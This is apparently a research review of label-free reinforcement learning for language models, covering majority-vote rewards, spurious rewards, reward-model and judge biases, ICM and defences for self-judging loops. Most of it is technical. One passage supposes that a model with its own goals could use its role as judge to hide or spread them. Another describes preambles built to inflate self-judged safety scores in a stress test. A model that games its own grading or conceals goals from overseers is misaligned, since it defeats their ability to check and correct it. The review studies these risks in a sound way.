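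He and colleagues also trained the same model, one problem at a time, on six problems where the highest-scoring sample was usually wrong, again rewarding low entropy. The model's answers to two problems outside this training changed from wrong to right. The same two had changed in the earlier single-problem experiment, where the model's most certain sample was usually correct already. Training on an unrelated mistake seems to have sharpened the model's answers in general, which helped where its confidence favoured the right answer and would presumably hurt where it favoured a wrong one.

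### Gains from meaningless rewards

A more sceptical explanation is that labels hardly matter for some models. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, some of which were unrelated to correctness. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4 per cent before this training.

| Reward | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gold labels | 29.1 |
| Majority vote of the untrained model | 27.1 |
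| Wrong majority answers only | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Voting beat random rewards by less than 6 points, so most of its gain on this test did not depend on the labels being informative. Llama and OLMo models mostly failed to improve under the meaningless rewards, and some got worse.

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the model's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The model did this in 65 per cent of its answers before training and in more than 90 per cent afterwards. Answers with code were right 61 per cent of the time, and those without it at most 35 per cent. Making the untrained model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4 per cent.

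Random rewards push equally often in both directions, so it is less clear why they should strengthen this habit. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a part of GRPO that stops an update from raising a token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20 per cent. A token with a probability of 0.50 reaches that limit at 0.60, but one with a probability of 0.85 never reaches it, because its limit would be 1.02 and no probability can exceed 1. Random updates can therefore favour whatever the model already does most. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the gains did not reliably appear. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that this bias is too weak to teach the model anything directly, and they also report gains from random rewards in Llama models.

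Memorized test questions may account for some of the improvement. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen completed the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.8 per cent. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any. Wu and colleagues then trained on freshly generated arithmetic, which no model could have memorized. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards and wrong majority labels produced at most small, unstable gains.

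Memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, preceded by an instruction to solve a maths problem. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent. The training prompts contained no problem for the model to remember, but the instruction could still elicit a useful way of answering. The task matters as well as the model. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), meaningless rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of task.

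These findings weaken the evidence from accuracy more than the evidence from gradients. A random reward has an expected update of zero before clipping, and Wilson and Huang found that its update did not consistently align with the gold-label update at any batch size. The vote update did align with it, on Llama models too. Voting has also improved Llama's accuracy in other experiments. In one that Wilson and Huang cite, a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 56.2 to 59.1 per cent with voting and to 60.4 per cent with gold labels. The vote therefore carries information that a random reward lacks, though on Qwen models this information may explain only a small part of the gain.

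The 32-problem result is more vulnerable to the sceptical explanation. Wu and colleagues found signs that the Qwen2.5 models had memorized AIME 2024 and AMC problems, and similar signs in the Qwen3 series. Training with random rewards on the same 32 problems, then testing on newly written ones, would show whether the model had learned anything from the wrong votes.

### Why long runs still collapse

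The measurements of harmless errors stop early, after 20 steps of 256 questions, or 5,120 questions in total. The voting run by Shafayat and colleagues, which used only 16 questions per step, was still improving after that many questions. It peaked between 6,400 and 9,600 questions and later collapsed.

The collapse more likely comes from a change in the model's errors than from the small batches. As a model starts to favour a particular style or answer, its wrong votes on different questions begin to reward the same thing. In the extreme case, a model answers "0" to everything, so every wrong vote pushes in the same direction and no batch is large enough to cancel it. Wilson and Huang estimate that the shared gold signal overtakes the question-specific part at about 37 to 66 questions, but batches can be smaller than that if errors are unrelated, because many small batches of new questions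 average out much as one large batch does.

Training repeatedly on the same questions can entrench wrong answers to them, as it did with the 32 problems, but the model stops drifting once its samples agree. After 600 steps on an ordinary set of 32 problems, its KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057. Wilson and Huang's warning that errors could accumulate when questions repeat is therefore consistent with the experiments by He and colleagues, in which small datasets were the stable ones, because the warning is about entrenched answers and the stability is about drift.

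Average accuracy cannot distinguish these kinds of damage. Gupta and Joshi cite pooled results from three models, in which self-generated rewards caused the models to lose the ability to solve 21.6 per cent of problems and learn to solve only 0.7 per cent, while accuracy on single answers stayed flat or rose. Three experiments would better separate the explanations.

| Experiment | If shared errors cause the damage | If each question is sharpened separately | If training mainly brings out existing skills |
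|---|---|---|---|
| Train on equal shares of unrelated wrong majorities or wrong majorities that follow one rule, then test on new questions where the rule fails | Only the shared rule makes new answers worse | Neither affects new answers | Both have similar effects |
| Replace the votes with random rewards | Most of the gain disappears | Most of the gain disappears | Most of the gain remains |
| Measure the alignment of errors throughout a run that collapses | It rises before accuracy falls | It need not rise | It need not rise |

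For the first experiment, one dataset could contain assorted mistakes in arithmetic and geography, and the other could contain questions about capitals that are not the largest city. Both would need the same number of wrong majority answers, with the same level of confidence. Wilson and Huang's length rule comes closest to this design, but they used it only to calculate the direction of a single update and did not train a model on it.

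## What changes when there is no answer key, as with honesty and values?

Most of the evidence that wrong labels can cancel out comes from mathematics, where a long solution and a short one get the same reward if they end in the same number. Advice, summaries and refusals have no final answer to check, so developers score the whole text, and its length and tone can directly affect the reward.

Wilson and Huang predict that self-made labels will fail on widely held misconceptions because shared errors do not cancel, but they did not test this. The claim that errors about honesty, helpfulness and safety are more coherent than errors in arithmetic is therefore an inference. Experiments that found consistent biases in judges and reward models make it plausible, but those experiments did not measure how the resulting updates add up on prompts about these topics.

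### Confident wording

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models score an answer higher when it comes with a statement of high confidence. They compared two copies of answers from RewardBench, one followed by a stated confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other by a confidence of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the answer was the rejected one in its original pair. Language models also stated high confidence more often after preference training than before it.

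That experiment used a number at the end of the answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, instead tested wording on five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five favoured a wrong answer without the hedge over the same answer with it. Adding the hedge to the right answer reduced the reward models' accuracy at picking it by 22.6 per cent on average.

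A small bias of this kind can have a large effect under GRPO. Suppose a model answers the Saskatchewan question eight times and says Saskatoon every time, four times bluntly and four times with a hedge. With gold labels, every reward is 0 and the policy does not change. If a reward model gives the blunt answers a bonus of $b$ and the answers are otherwise equal, each reward is $b/2$ above or below the group's mean, and the standard deviation is also $b/2$. Each blunt answer then gets an advantage of +1 and each hedged one −1, however small $b$ is. The same happens on a question where all eight answers are right. Real reward models respond to other differences too, which dilutes the effect, but the bias still pushes towards bluntness on every question, so a larger batch doesn't cancel it.

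Fein and colleagues also found evidence that the bias comes from much the same feature on different questions. For each reward model, they subtracted the average internal activation for blunt answers from the average for hedged ones, then removed the resulting direction from the model's activations. This significantly reduced the bias in all five models. Errors produced by such a uniform feature are probably related, although a direction in activations is not the same as a direction of training updates. The same method did not work for the biases toward flattery and particular models' writing styles, so those are probably more complicated.

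Reward models can be biased in opposite directions. In a test with school mathematics, an older reward model scored right answers above wrong ones more often when the right answers were padded from about 171 words to about 477. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, did so less often when the right answers were padded. A policy trained on the newer models could learn to be too brief on every prompt, which is as much a shared error as being too wordy.

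### Do judges favour their own writing?

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) measured this bias using conversations in which people had chosen between answers from two models. As the judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 per cent of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5 per cent of the time when they preferred the other model's.

Wataoka and colleagues traced model judges' preference for their own answers to perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. Most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and to about the same extent whether or not they had written the answers themselves.

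This explanation matters when a model is trained on its own judgments. A preference for probable text would lead the model to favour the more probable of its own two answers, whereas a preference for its own text would not distinguish between them. The judging prompt would then partly reproduce the likelihood reward, which strengthens whatever the model already favours, and an answer like Saskatoon would score higher because it is familiar. This too is an inference, because Wataoka and colleagues did not train any model on the verdicts.

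*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) later challenged the finding. It points out that a judge often votes for its own wrong answer on questions it finds hard, where it might vote for any model's wrong answer. The researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and compared the votes. Over 37,448 evaluation pairs, this control accounted for 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference.

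The other results were mixed. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 32.9 per cent, 4.7 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 65.4 per cent, 23.3 points more than it gave other models', but this result is based on only 58 questions.

The control is less reassuring for training than it sounds. A judge that cannot recognize a wrong answer will mislabel it no matter who wrote it, and in a self-judging loop the model is judging its own wrong answers.

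Perplexity does not seem to fully explain self-preference either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the quarter of answers to which each judge assigned the highest probability. Its measure of self-preference, which is 1 when there is none, was still 1.48 on programming problems, though only 1.03 on health questions. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the direction of the bias in raw scores varied among ten recent judges. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers 0.86 points higher than others', while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared under controls.

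A judge may share the policy's biases even when it is a different model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites findings that judges favour models that behave like themselves. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) similarly notes that averaging the ratings of a panel of judges removes random disagreement but leaves shared biases in place. Language-model judges' ratings of how wordy a model was had a correlation of 0.87 with the raw length of its responses, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

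### Labels that predict one another

The strongest evidence that self-made labels can work without an answer key comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), assigns labels to a whole dataset together. It looks for a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ and labels $y_i$ with a high score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

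The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well the pretrained model can guess each label after reading the others in its prompt. $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The contradiction term is needed because labelling everything "true" would also be highly predictable. The search runs as follows:

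1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the rest.
3. Resolve any contradictions in whichever way scores best.
4. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$, keep it only with a probability that shrinks as the loss grows and as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the labels. The table gives accuracy on separate test questions.

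| Task | ICM labels | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 77.0 | 78.1 (gold) |
| Telling true answers from false on TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 (gold) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0 | 65.5 (one crowd worker per pair) |

They also used a version of the method to label 5,000 pairs, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another Anthropic reward model scored this assistant about the same on average as one trained with production-grade human labels. The assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

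ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way of knowing about this preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

A more worrying case arises when a concept salient to the model is wrong. Suppose that a dataset contains 100 claims about capitals, and that the rule "the capital is the largest city" gives the wrong label for 25 of them. If all the labels follow the rule and the model predicts each with probability 0.95, the log probabilities sum to $100 \log 0.95 = -5.1$. If the labels are correct but the model gives the 25 exceptions only 0.40 each, the sum is −26.8. The rule's labels therefore score higher, and the contradiction term does not help, because both sets name one capital per province. The outcome would change if seeing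 the other exceptions made the model more likely to predict small capitals. If it then predicted every correct label with probability 0.97, the sum would be −3.0 and the correct labels would score higher.

### When a different concept is easier to find

TruthfulQA's questions target common misconceptions, which should make it a good test of this. But Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that the contradiction check on that dataset used the gold labels. It forced all the false answers to a question to share one label and all the true ones to share the other, so one obviously false answer could settle the labels of the rest. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy fell only moderately without the check, so the leak probably does not explain the whole result.

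Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On the helpfulness data, its label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 per cent before the search had finished labelling 256 examples. They did better with a simpler method, which put the model's predictions from one round into the prompt for the next and removed contradictions. Fine-tuning on the resulting labels closed 91 to 99 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on gold labels. The good results on these datasets may therefore be due more to how easy the concepts are to elicit than to ICM itself.

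Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets with a competing concept. In one, the model had to pick the correct of two solutions to a school mathematics problem, while the prompt described a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most of the label-free methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a speaker is more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar.

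Another test used statements from a fact-checking website, labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether the statements were accurate, the labels that nearly every method produced matched political leaning better than accuracy. Under the coherence argument, this kind of shared error should be harmful, because the labels follow one wrong rule across the whole dataset.

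The same methods did little to identify questions with no right answer. On a mixture of mathematics and political opinions, their confidence scores were about as high for the opinions as for the mathematics. A developer who kept only high-confidence labels would train the model on many opinions as if they were facts.

Canavan and colleagues used prompts and simple classifiers on the model's activations, and they replaced ICM with a method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. Their results show that labels can end up reflecting the wrong concept. They did no fine-tuning, so the effect of training a model on those labels can only be inferred.

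### When the labels are worse than the model

Relying on outside labels has its own risk, because people may be worse judges than the model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imitated this situation by having a small model label data for a much larger one. They measured how much of the gap between the weak teacher and a student trained on gold labels the new student recovered:

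$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with gold labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

If the teacher scores 60 per cent and gold labels would give 90, a student at 67.5 has recovered a quarter of the gap.

Students usually did better than their teachers, but they also learned some of the teachers' mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) writes the loss as

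$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y_w\big) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, $f(x)$ is the student's prediction, $y_w$ is the teacher's label and $\hat f(x)$ is the student's own top answer. The weight $\gamma$ starts at 0 and grows during training.

Suppose there are two possible answers and the student gives probability $p$ to the one that the teacher rejects. While that remains the student's top answer, the derivative of the loss with respect to its log-odds is

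$$(1-\gamma)\,p - \gamma\,(1-p) = p - \gamma$$

Training therefore moves $p$ towards $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is above one half, the student can keep its answer even when the teacher's label disagrees. If $\gamma$ is below one half, $p$ eventually falls below one half too, the student's top answer changes to the teacher's, and both terms then favor that answer. This analysis treats each example in isolation, but it shows how much weight the student's own answer needs for the student to keep it.

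With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the confidence term raised the median recovery on 22 language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent, mainly because the student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. In this case, simply deferring to the teacher's labels would have entrenched its errors. The term slightly hurt smaller students, presumably because they were not as far ahead of their teachers in accuracy. As with noisy preference labels, overruling the teacher helps only where the student is more accurate.

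The evidence is weaker for preferences. In the reward-modelling experiments, where the task was to predict which answer people would prefer, students trained on weak labels without the confidence term usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found that a confidence term helped only slightly on harmlessness data with GPT-2 models. The term had a weight of 0.2, which by the calculation above is too low for a student to keep its own answer when a label contradicts it.

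A developer can also train a separate rule for when to trust the teacher's labels, as in *Trust Functions* (2026). On questions about social situations, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 72.2 per cent with all the teacher's weak labels, 74.7 with the learned rule and 73.4 with gold labels. But a student that does well on familiar data may do worse elsewhere, a problem *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines in reward models trained on weak labels and tested on different kinds of preferences.

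### Could model-made feedback amplify bad values?

The general argument against model-generated feedback is that it can amplify alignment failures as well as factual errors. A model that flatters users may give high grades to flattering answers. Training on those grades makes flattery more common, and the updated model then grades the next round. In a stronger version of the argument, a model with its own goals could use its role as judge to hide them or pass them on.

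Some evidence for the first version comes from the self-judging experiments on safety questions, where one small model's answers became much less safe without any added label errors. But that model was a poor judge to begin with, which is different from having a consistent bad value. None of the training experiments discussed here tests the stronger version.

The best reply is that most false or harmful patterns would make poor labels by the model's own standards. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defines coherence as the joint probability of a model's behaviours, so a coherent set of labels can be described in few bits using a code based on the pretrained model's probabilities. The paper argues that the pretrained model is the best practical choice because it has learned from the largest available sample of text. Arbitrary errors take many bits to describe. If the model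 gives each of 25 wrong labels a probability of 0.1, they need 83 bits in total, while the right labels at 0.9 would need about 4.

This reply works best against scattered errors, which also tend to cancel out in a large batch. It works less well against common misconceptions, which have short descriptions because people have written them down so often. Flattery and political slant may have short descriptions for the same reason.

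The protection also depends on keeping the pretrained model fixed as the scorer, as ICM does while it searches for labels. A self-judging loop replaces the scorer after every round. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained on about 30,000 examples and let the model produce new labels as it learned, some runs collapsed to 50 to 55 per cent accuracy within two passes through the data. As with majority votes, fixing the labels at the start prevented the collapse but would not have removed the original errors.

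## Which safeguards work without new outside labels?

Developers can keep the labels fixed from the start, which requires no new outside labels. They can also weaken the feedback loop without new outside labels by separating the judge from the learner, combining several views of a question, keeping unpopular answers among the samples, or making smaller updates when the labels are uncertain.

### Separate the judge from the learner

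When one model both writes and judges, wrong labels can damage its judging through the shared parameters. The projection defence in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* shrinks the part of each update that would change the model's verdicts. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer samples 16 questions and an answer to each from the starting model.
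2. At the start of each round, the developer computes a verdict score for each answer, which is the log probability of the verdict "safe" minus that of "unsafe", and the gradient of each score.
3. The developer builds a matrix $Q$ whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same directions as these gradients.
4. During training, each planned parameter change $\Delta$ becomes $\Delta - \alpha\,QQ^\top\Delta$.

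At the recommended $\alpha = 0.5$, this halves the change that a linear approximation predicts in the 16 scores and leaves the rest of the update unchanged. It needs no gold labels because it uses only the sensitivity of the verdicts, not their accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues tested the defence under conditions designed to make self-judging fail. In one test, they trained mainly on questions where the model's verdicts disagreed most with GPT-5's. In another, a separate model learned to write short preambles that raised the scores the model gave its own answers without making those answers safer. After three rounds, the share of safe answers was 2.9 to 34.5 percentage points higher with the defence than without it, depending on the model and the test. The table gives the share for Llama-3.1-8B.

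| Training method | Ordinary questions | Most disputed questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| Current model as judge | 92.2 | 74.5 |
| Current model as judge, shorter updates | – | 79.4 |
| Current model as judge, random directions reduced | – | 79.9 |
| Current model as judge, projection | 91.9 | 85.2 |
| Frozen starting model as judge | 91.5 | 87.7 |

Shortening the ordinary updates to the same length raised the share on the disputed questions from 74.5 to 79.4 per cent, so nearly half of the gain there probably came from taking smaller steps and the rest from choosing the right directions. A frozen judge did better than projection here, but with Qwen2.5-7B it ended lower, at 79.4 per cent against 81.7. These are single runs, so they do not establish which remedy is better in general.

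Projection added only 2.4 per cent to the training time, along with about 4 GB of graphics memory and 13 GB of ordinary memory. With ordinary questions, it lowered the three stronger models' scores by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. It also prevented most of the decline in Llama-3.2-3B, whose share of safe answers ended at 84.4 per cent instead of 45.4. But that model had started at 88.6 per cent, so it would have been safer not to train it on its own judgements.

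The defence limits changes to the verdicts whether or not they are improvements. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where the judging gradient was $(1, 0)$, an answer gradient of $(0.6, 0.8)$ improved the judge and one of $(-0.2, 0.9)$ made it worse. Projection turns them into $(0.3, 0.8)$ and $(-0.1, 0.9)$, halving both the benefit and the harm. Zhu and colleagues measured both effects using gold labels that the defence never used. Weighted by squared length, 45 per cent of what the defence removed in ordinary training would have improved the judge and 40 per cent would have harmed it. On the disputed questions, the shares were 15 and 76 per cent. A judge that already approves of Saskatoon would keep much of that error under projection, and all of it if frozen.

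Labels from a frozen model can also go stale. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tested a compromise in which a second copy of the model, the teacher, changes slowly. For each question, the majority answer among eight samples from the teacher becomes the label for the student. After every step, the teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow a\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

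The weight $a$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. At 0.99, the contribution of the teacher's old parameters halves in about 69 steps. At 0.9999, this takes about 6,900 steps. The teacher therefore follows the student at first and is almost frozen by the end of a run of a few hundred steps. The table shows accuracy after training on about 14,000 problems from the DAPO set.

| Source of labels | Qwen3-8B: MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B: AMC | Llama-3.2-3B: MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B: AMC |
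|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own vote | 78.6 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 17.6 |
| Teacher, never updated | 78.0 | 51.7 | 45.0 | 17.9 |
| Teacher, slowly updated | 80.6 | 54.4 | 49.8 | 19.7 |
| Gold labels | 86.6 | 61.8 | 49.4 | 25.9 |

The slowly updated teacher beat the frozen one in all four columns. A frozen teacher keeps giving the starting model's wrong answers even on questions that the student has since learned to answer. The slow teacher needs eight extra samples per question, but it takes little extra memory if training already keeps a reference model for a KL penalty. It does not remove errors that both copies started with, and it gradually picks up any bias that the student acquires during training.

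### Ask more than one view

Three voters can correct one another only if they make different mistakes. If each is right with probability $p$ on a question with two possible answers, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The table applies this to 1,000 questions. In the middle row, all three voters are wrong on the same 300 questions.

| Voters | Each voter right | Majority right | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong |
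|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent accurate, independent errors | 700 | 784 | 343 | 27 |
| 70 per cent accurate, identical errors | 700 | 700 | 700 | 300 |
| 40 per cent accurate, independent errors | 400 | 352 | 64 | 216 |

Keeping only the unanimous answers would make 93 per cent of the labels correct if the voters' errors were independent. If their errors are identical, every vote is unanimous, so the labels are no more accurate than one voter's. When each voter is usually wrong, independent errors make the unanimous labels less accurate than one voter's.

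Tan and colleagues built a method called RLER around this idea, to reduce the noise, coupling and skew they had measured in single-policy rewards. In its default form, it trains two policies from the same starting model, each on a different half of the questions. For every question, each policy samples eight answers, and the pooled vote selects a winner. The reward for an answer is

$$r = (1-a)\,\bar p + a\,h$$

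where $\bar p$ is the answer's share of the pooled vote, $h$ is 1 for the winner and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is the ensemble's confidence in the winner. When confidence is low, the reward stays close to the vote share, and training uses fewer of the winner's samples. After training, the developer merges the policies into one model, so running it costs no more than before.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.5 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with RLER, compared with 35.3 with the best single-policy method, a version of Co-rewarding, and 38.9 with gold labels. RLER trailed gold labels by much more on synthetic arithmetic, which a model cannot have memorized. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71.5 per cent there with RLER using four policies, 60.4 with the best single-policy method and 93.2 with gold labels.

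The main drawback is that keeping two policies roughly doubles memory use. The number of samples stays the same because the policies share the usual sixteen.

The policies' common origin limits how much they can correct one another. At the start, the pooled vote was only 0.5 percentage points more accurate than the average policy's own vote. Training on different questions raised this advantage to 4.9 points, but it fell to 2.1 by the end. When the pooled majority was wrong, choosing samples by disagreement reduced the average reward error from 65.5 to 50.5 per cent, which is still very high for the questions that most need correction.

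A developer can also get a second set of labels by rewording the question. In another version of Co-rewarding, a separate model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases each question. The policy answers both versions, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other. An answer that depends on the exact wording then earns less reward.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on two versions of each question in the MATH problem set, exchanging the labels between them. The model then scored 93.7 per cent on grade-school mathematics, compared with 89.8 with ordinary voting. It scored 93.5 when trained on both versions without exchanging the labels, so most of the gain came from the extra questions. Exchanging labels helped more on harder tests, adding 1.0 point on MATH-500 and 1.5 on AMC.

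The rephrasing method doubles the number of questions to answer and needs a capable model to write the new versions. Training with it was stable on MATH but collapsed on the DAPO problems, perhaps because they left less room for varied rewording. The method also cannot catch a mistake that the model repeats when the question is reworded, and confusing largest cities with capitals is probably such a mistake.

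### Keep alternatives alive

Self-training can make single answers more accurate while reducing the chance that at least one of several answers is right. Tan and colleagues' model gave at least one right answer in eight attempts on 54.8 per cent of problems before training and 52.8 per cent after RLER. The other label-free methods lowered the figure more than RLER did.

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, try to keep less common right answers among the samples with a method called EVOL-RL. It splits the samples into those that match the majority answer and those that don't, then gives each a novelty score $u$ between 0 and 1. To compute the score, a separate program turns each line of reasoning into a list of numbers and compares it with the others. Reasoning that closely resembles the rest of its group, or nearly duplicates any other sample, gets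 a low score. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5u & \text{if the answer matches the majority} \\ -1 + 0.5u & \text{if it gives a different answer} \\ -1 & \text{if it gives no readable answer} \end{cases}$$

The method also adds an entropy bonus, which makes the model less certain about its next token. Grandvalet and Bengio used the opposite entropy term to make classifiers more confident. The method also loosens GRPO's upper limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability, so that rare answers with a high advantage can gain more probability.

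Across two Qwen models, three training sets and five tests, EVOL-RL beat ordinary majority-vote training by an average of 5.3 percentage points on single answers, and by 11.8 points on the chance of at least one right answer in sixteen attempts. For example, Qwen3-4B's chance of at least one right answer in sixteen attempts on the AIME 2025 contest was 30.0 per cent before training. Training on MATH raised it to 39.9 per cent with EVOL-RL but lowered it to 28.6 per cent with majority voting.

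In one run with ordinary voting, the share of questions with a wrong majority answer that had at least one correct sampled answer fell from 45.1 to 38.3 per cent between steps 40 and 105. With EVOL-RL, it rose from 45.3 to 55.5 per cent. These figures do not follow the same questions over time, because the set of questions with wrong majorities changed as the models improved.

However, a majority answer always earns more than a minority one under this reward. In the Saskatchewan group, suppose the six Saskatoon answers earn evenly spaced rewards from 0.5 to 1, Regina earns −0.5 and Moose Jaw earns −1. Regina's advantage is −1.29, compared with −1.73 under an ordinary vote, but training still makes that answer less likely. Zhou and colleagues prove that a reward for variety preserves every correct line of reasoning, but their proof assumes that the reward already separates right answers from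 wrong ones.

A KL penalty against a fixed starting model also preserves alternatives, by making large changes costly. In the earlier three-answer example, the wrong answer starts at 0.50 and wins every vote. The penalty then limits its final probability to

$$\frac{0.5\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.5\,e^{1/\beta} + 0.5} = \sigma(1/\beta)$$

Keeping the wrong answer's probability at or below 0.60 requires $\beta \approx 2.5$, hundreds of times the values in some of the experiments described earlier. A penalty this strong would impose the same limit on a right answer that started at 0.50 and won every vote, so it would also prevent most of the improvement. Changing the penalty also did not prevent the eventual decline in most of He and colleagues' runs.

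Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ICPO*, instead give a larger bonus to answers that the model considers less probable. For each sampled answer, they average the probabilities of its tokens and call the result $q$. If $q_{\max}$ is the highest value in the group, the bonus for answer $k$ is

$$S_k = \delta \sum_{j:\,q_j > q_k} \frac{\log q_j}{\log q_k} - \delta \log q_{\max}$$

where $\delta$ sets the scale. For three answers with averages of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the bonuses are $0.75\delta$, $0.58\delta$ and $0.11\delta$. An extremely improbable answer gets less, because dividing by its large negative logarithm makes each ratio small. The developer adds this bonus to a verified reward for correctness and format, and caps it in proportion to that reward. The weight on the bonus grows during the first 40 per cent of training and then shrinks, since by then many of the remaining improbable answers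 may be noise.

Llama-3.1-8B averaged 47.1 per cent accuracy on general questions and 33.0 per cent on mathematics with ICPO, compared with 44.4 and 30.6 per cent with GRPO on the verified reward alone. Because ICPO also used the verified reward, these gains support combining confidence with outside checks but don't show that confidence works without them. If a majority vote replaced the verified reward and the majority answered Saskatoon, the largest bonuses could go to the least usual arguments for that answer.

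### Soften updates from uncertain votes

A narrow vote might have gone the other way with a different set of samples, so it makes sense to learn less from it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* develops this idea into a method called PC-Dr.DPO. It starts by splitting voting errors into two kinds. For a question with two possible answers, let $B$ be 1 if the model's more probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the chance that a vote of $m$ samples picks the less probable answer. The chance that the label is wrong is then

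$$U = B + (1-2B)\,V$$

More samples make the label more reliable when the model's top answer is right ($U = V$), but make the error more certain when that answer is wrong ($U = 1-V$). If $\rho$ is the chance that one sample is right, $V$ is at most $e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$, so sampling noise disappears quickly unless the model is nearly undecided. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels.

| Questions | 1 sample | 9 samples | 101 samples | Unlimited samples |
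|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sample right 60 per cent of the time | 40 | 27 | 2 | 0 |
| Each sample right 40 per cent of the time | 60 | 73 | 98 | 100 |
| Four of the first kind to one of the second | 44 | 36 | 21 | 20 |

PC-Dr.DPO deals only with the sampling noise. It pairs answers that match the label with answers that don't, and weights the pairs within each question by $p^{1/t}$, where $p$ is the policy's own probability for the labelled ranking and $t$ is twice the winner's share of the vote. A narrow vote makes $t$ small, which concentrates the weight on pairs the policy already ranks as labelled. Those pairs have small gradients under DPO, so the update tends to be smaller.

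For two pairs with $p = 0.3$ and $p = 0.7$, a nearly unanimous vote gives weights of about 0.40 and 0.60. If the winner has only a quarter of the vote, the weights are 0.16 and 0.84, and the average DPO push falls from 0.46 to 0.36. The effect may be weaker in practice because the reference model is the policy from the previous step. At the first update of each step, every margin is therefore zero and all pairs have equal weight. The weights can differ only in later updates within the same step.

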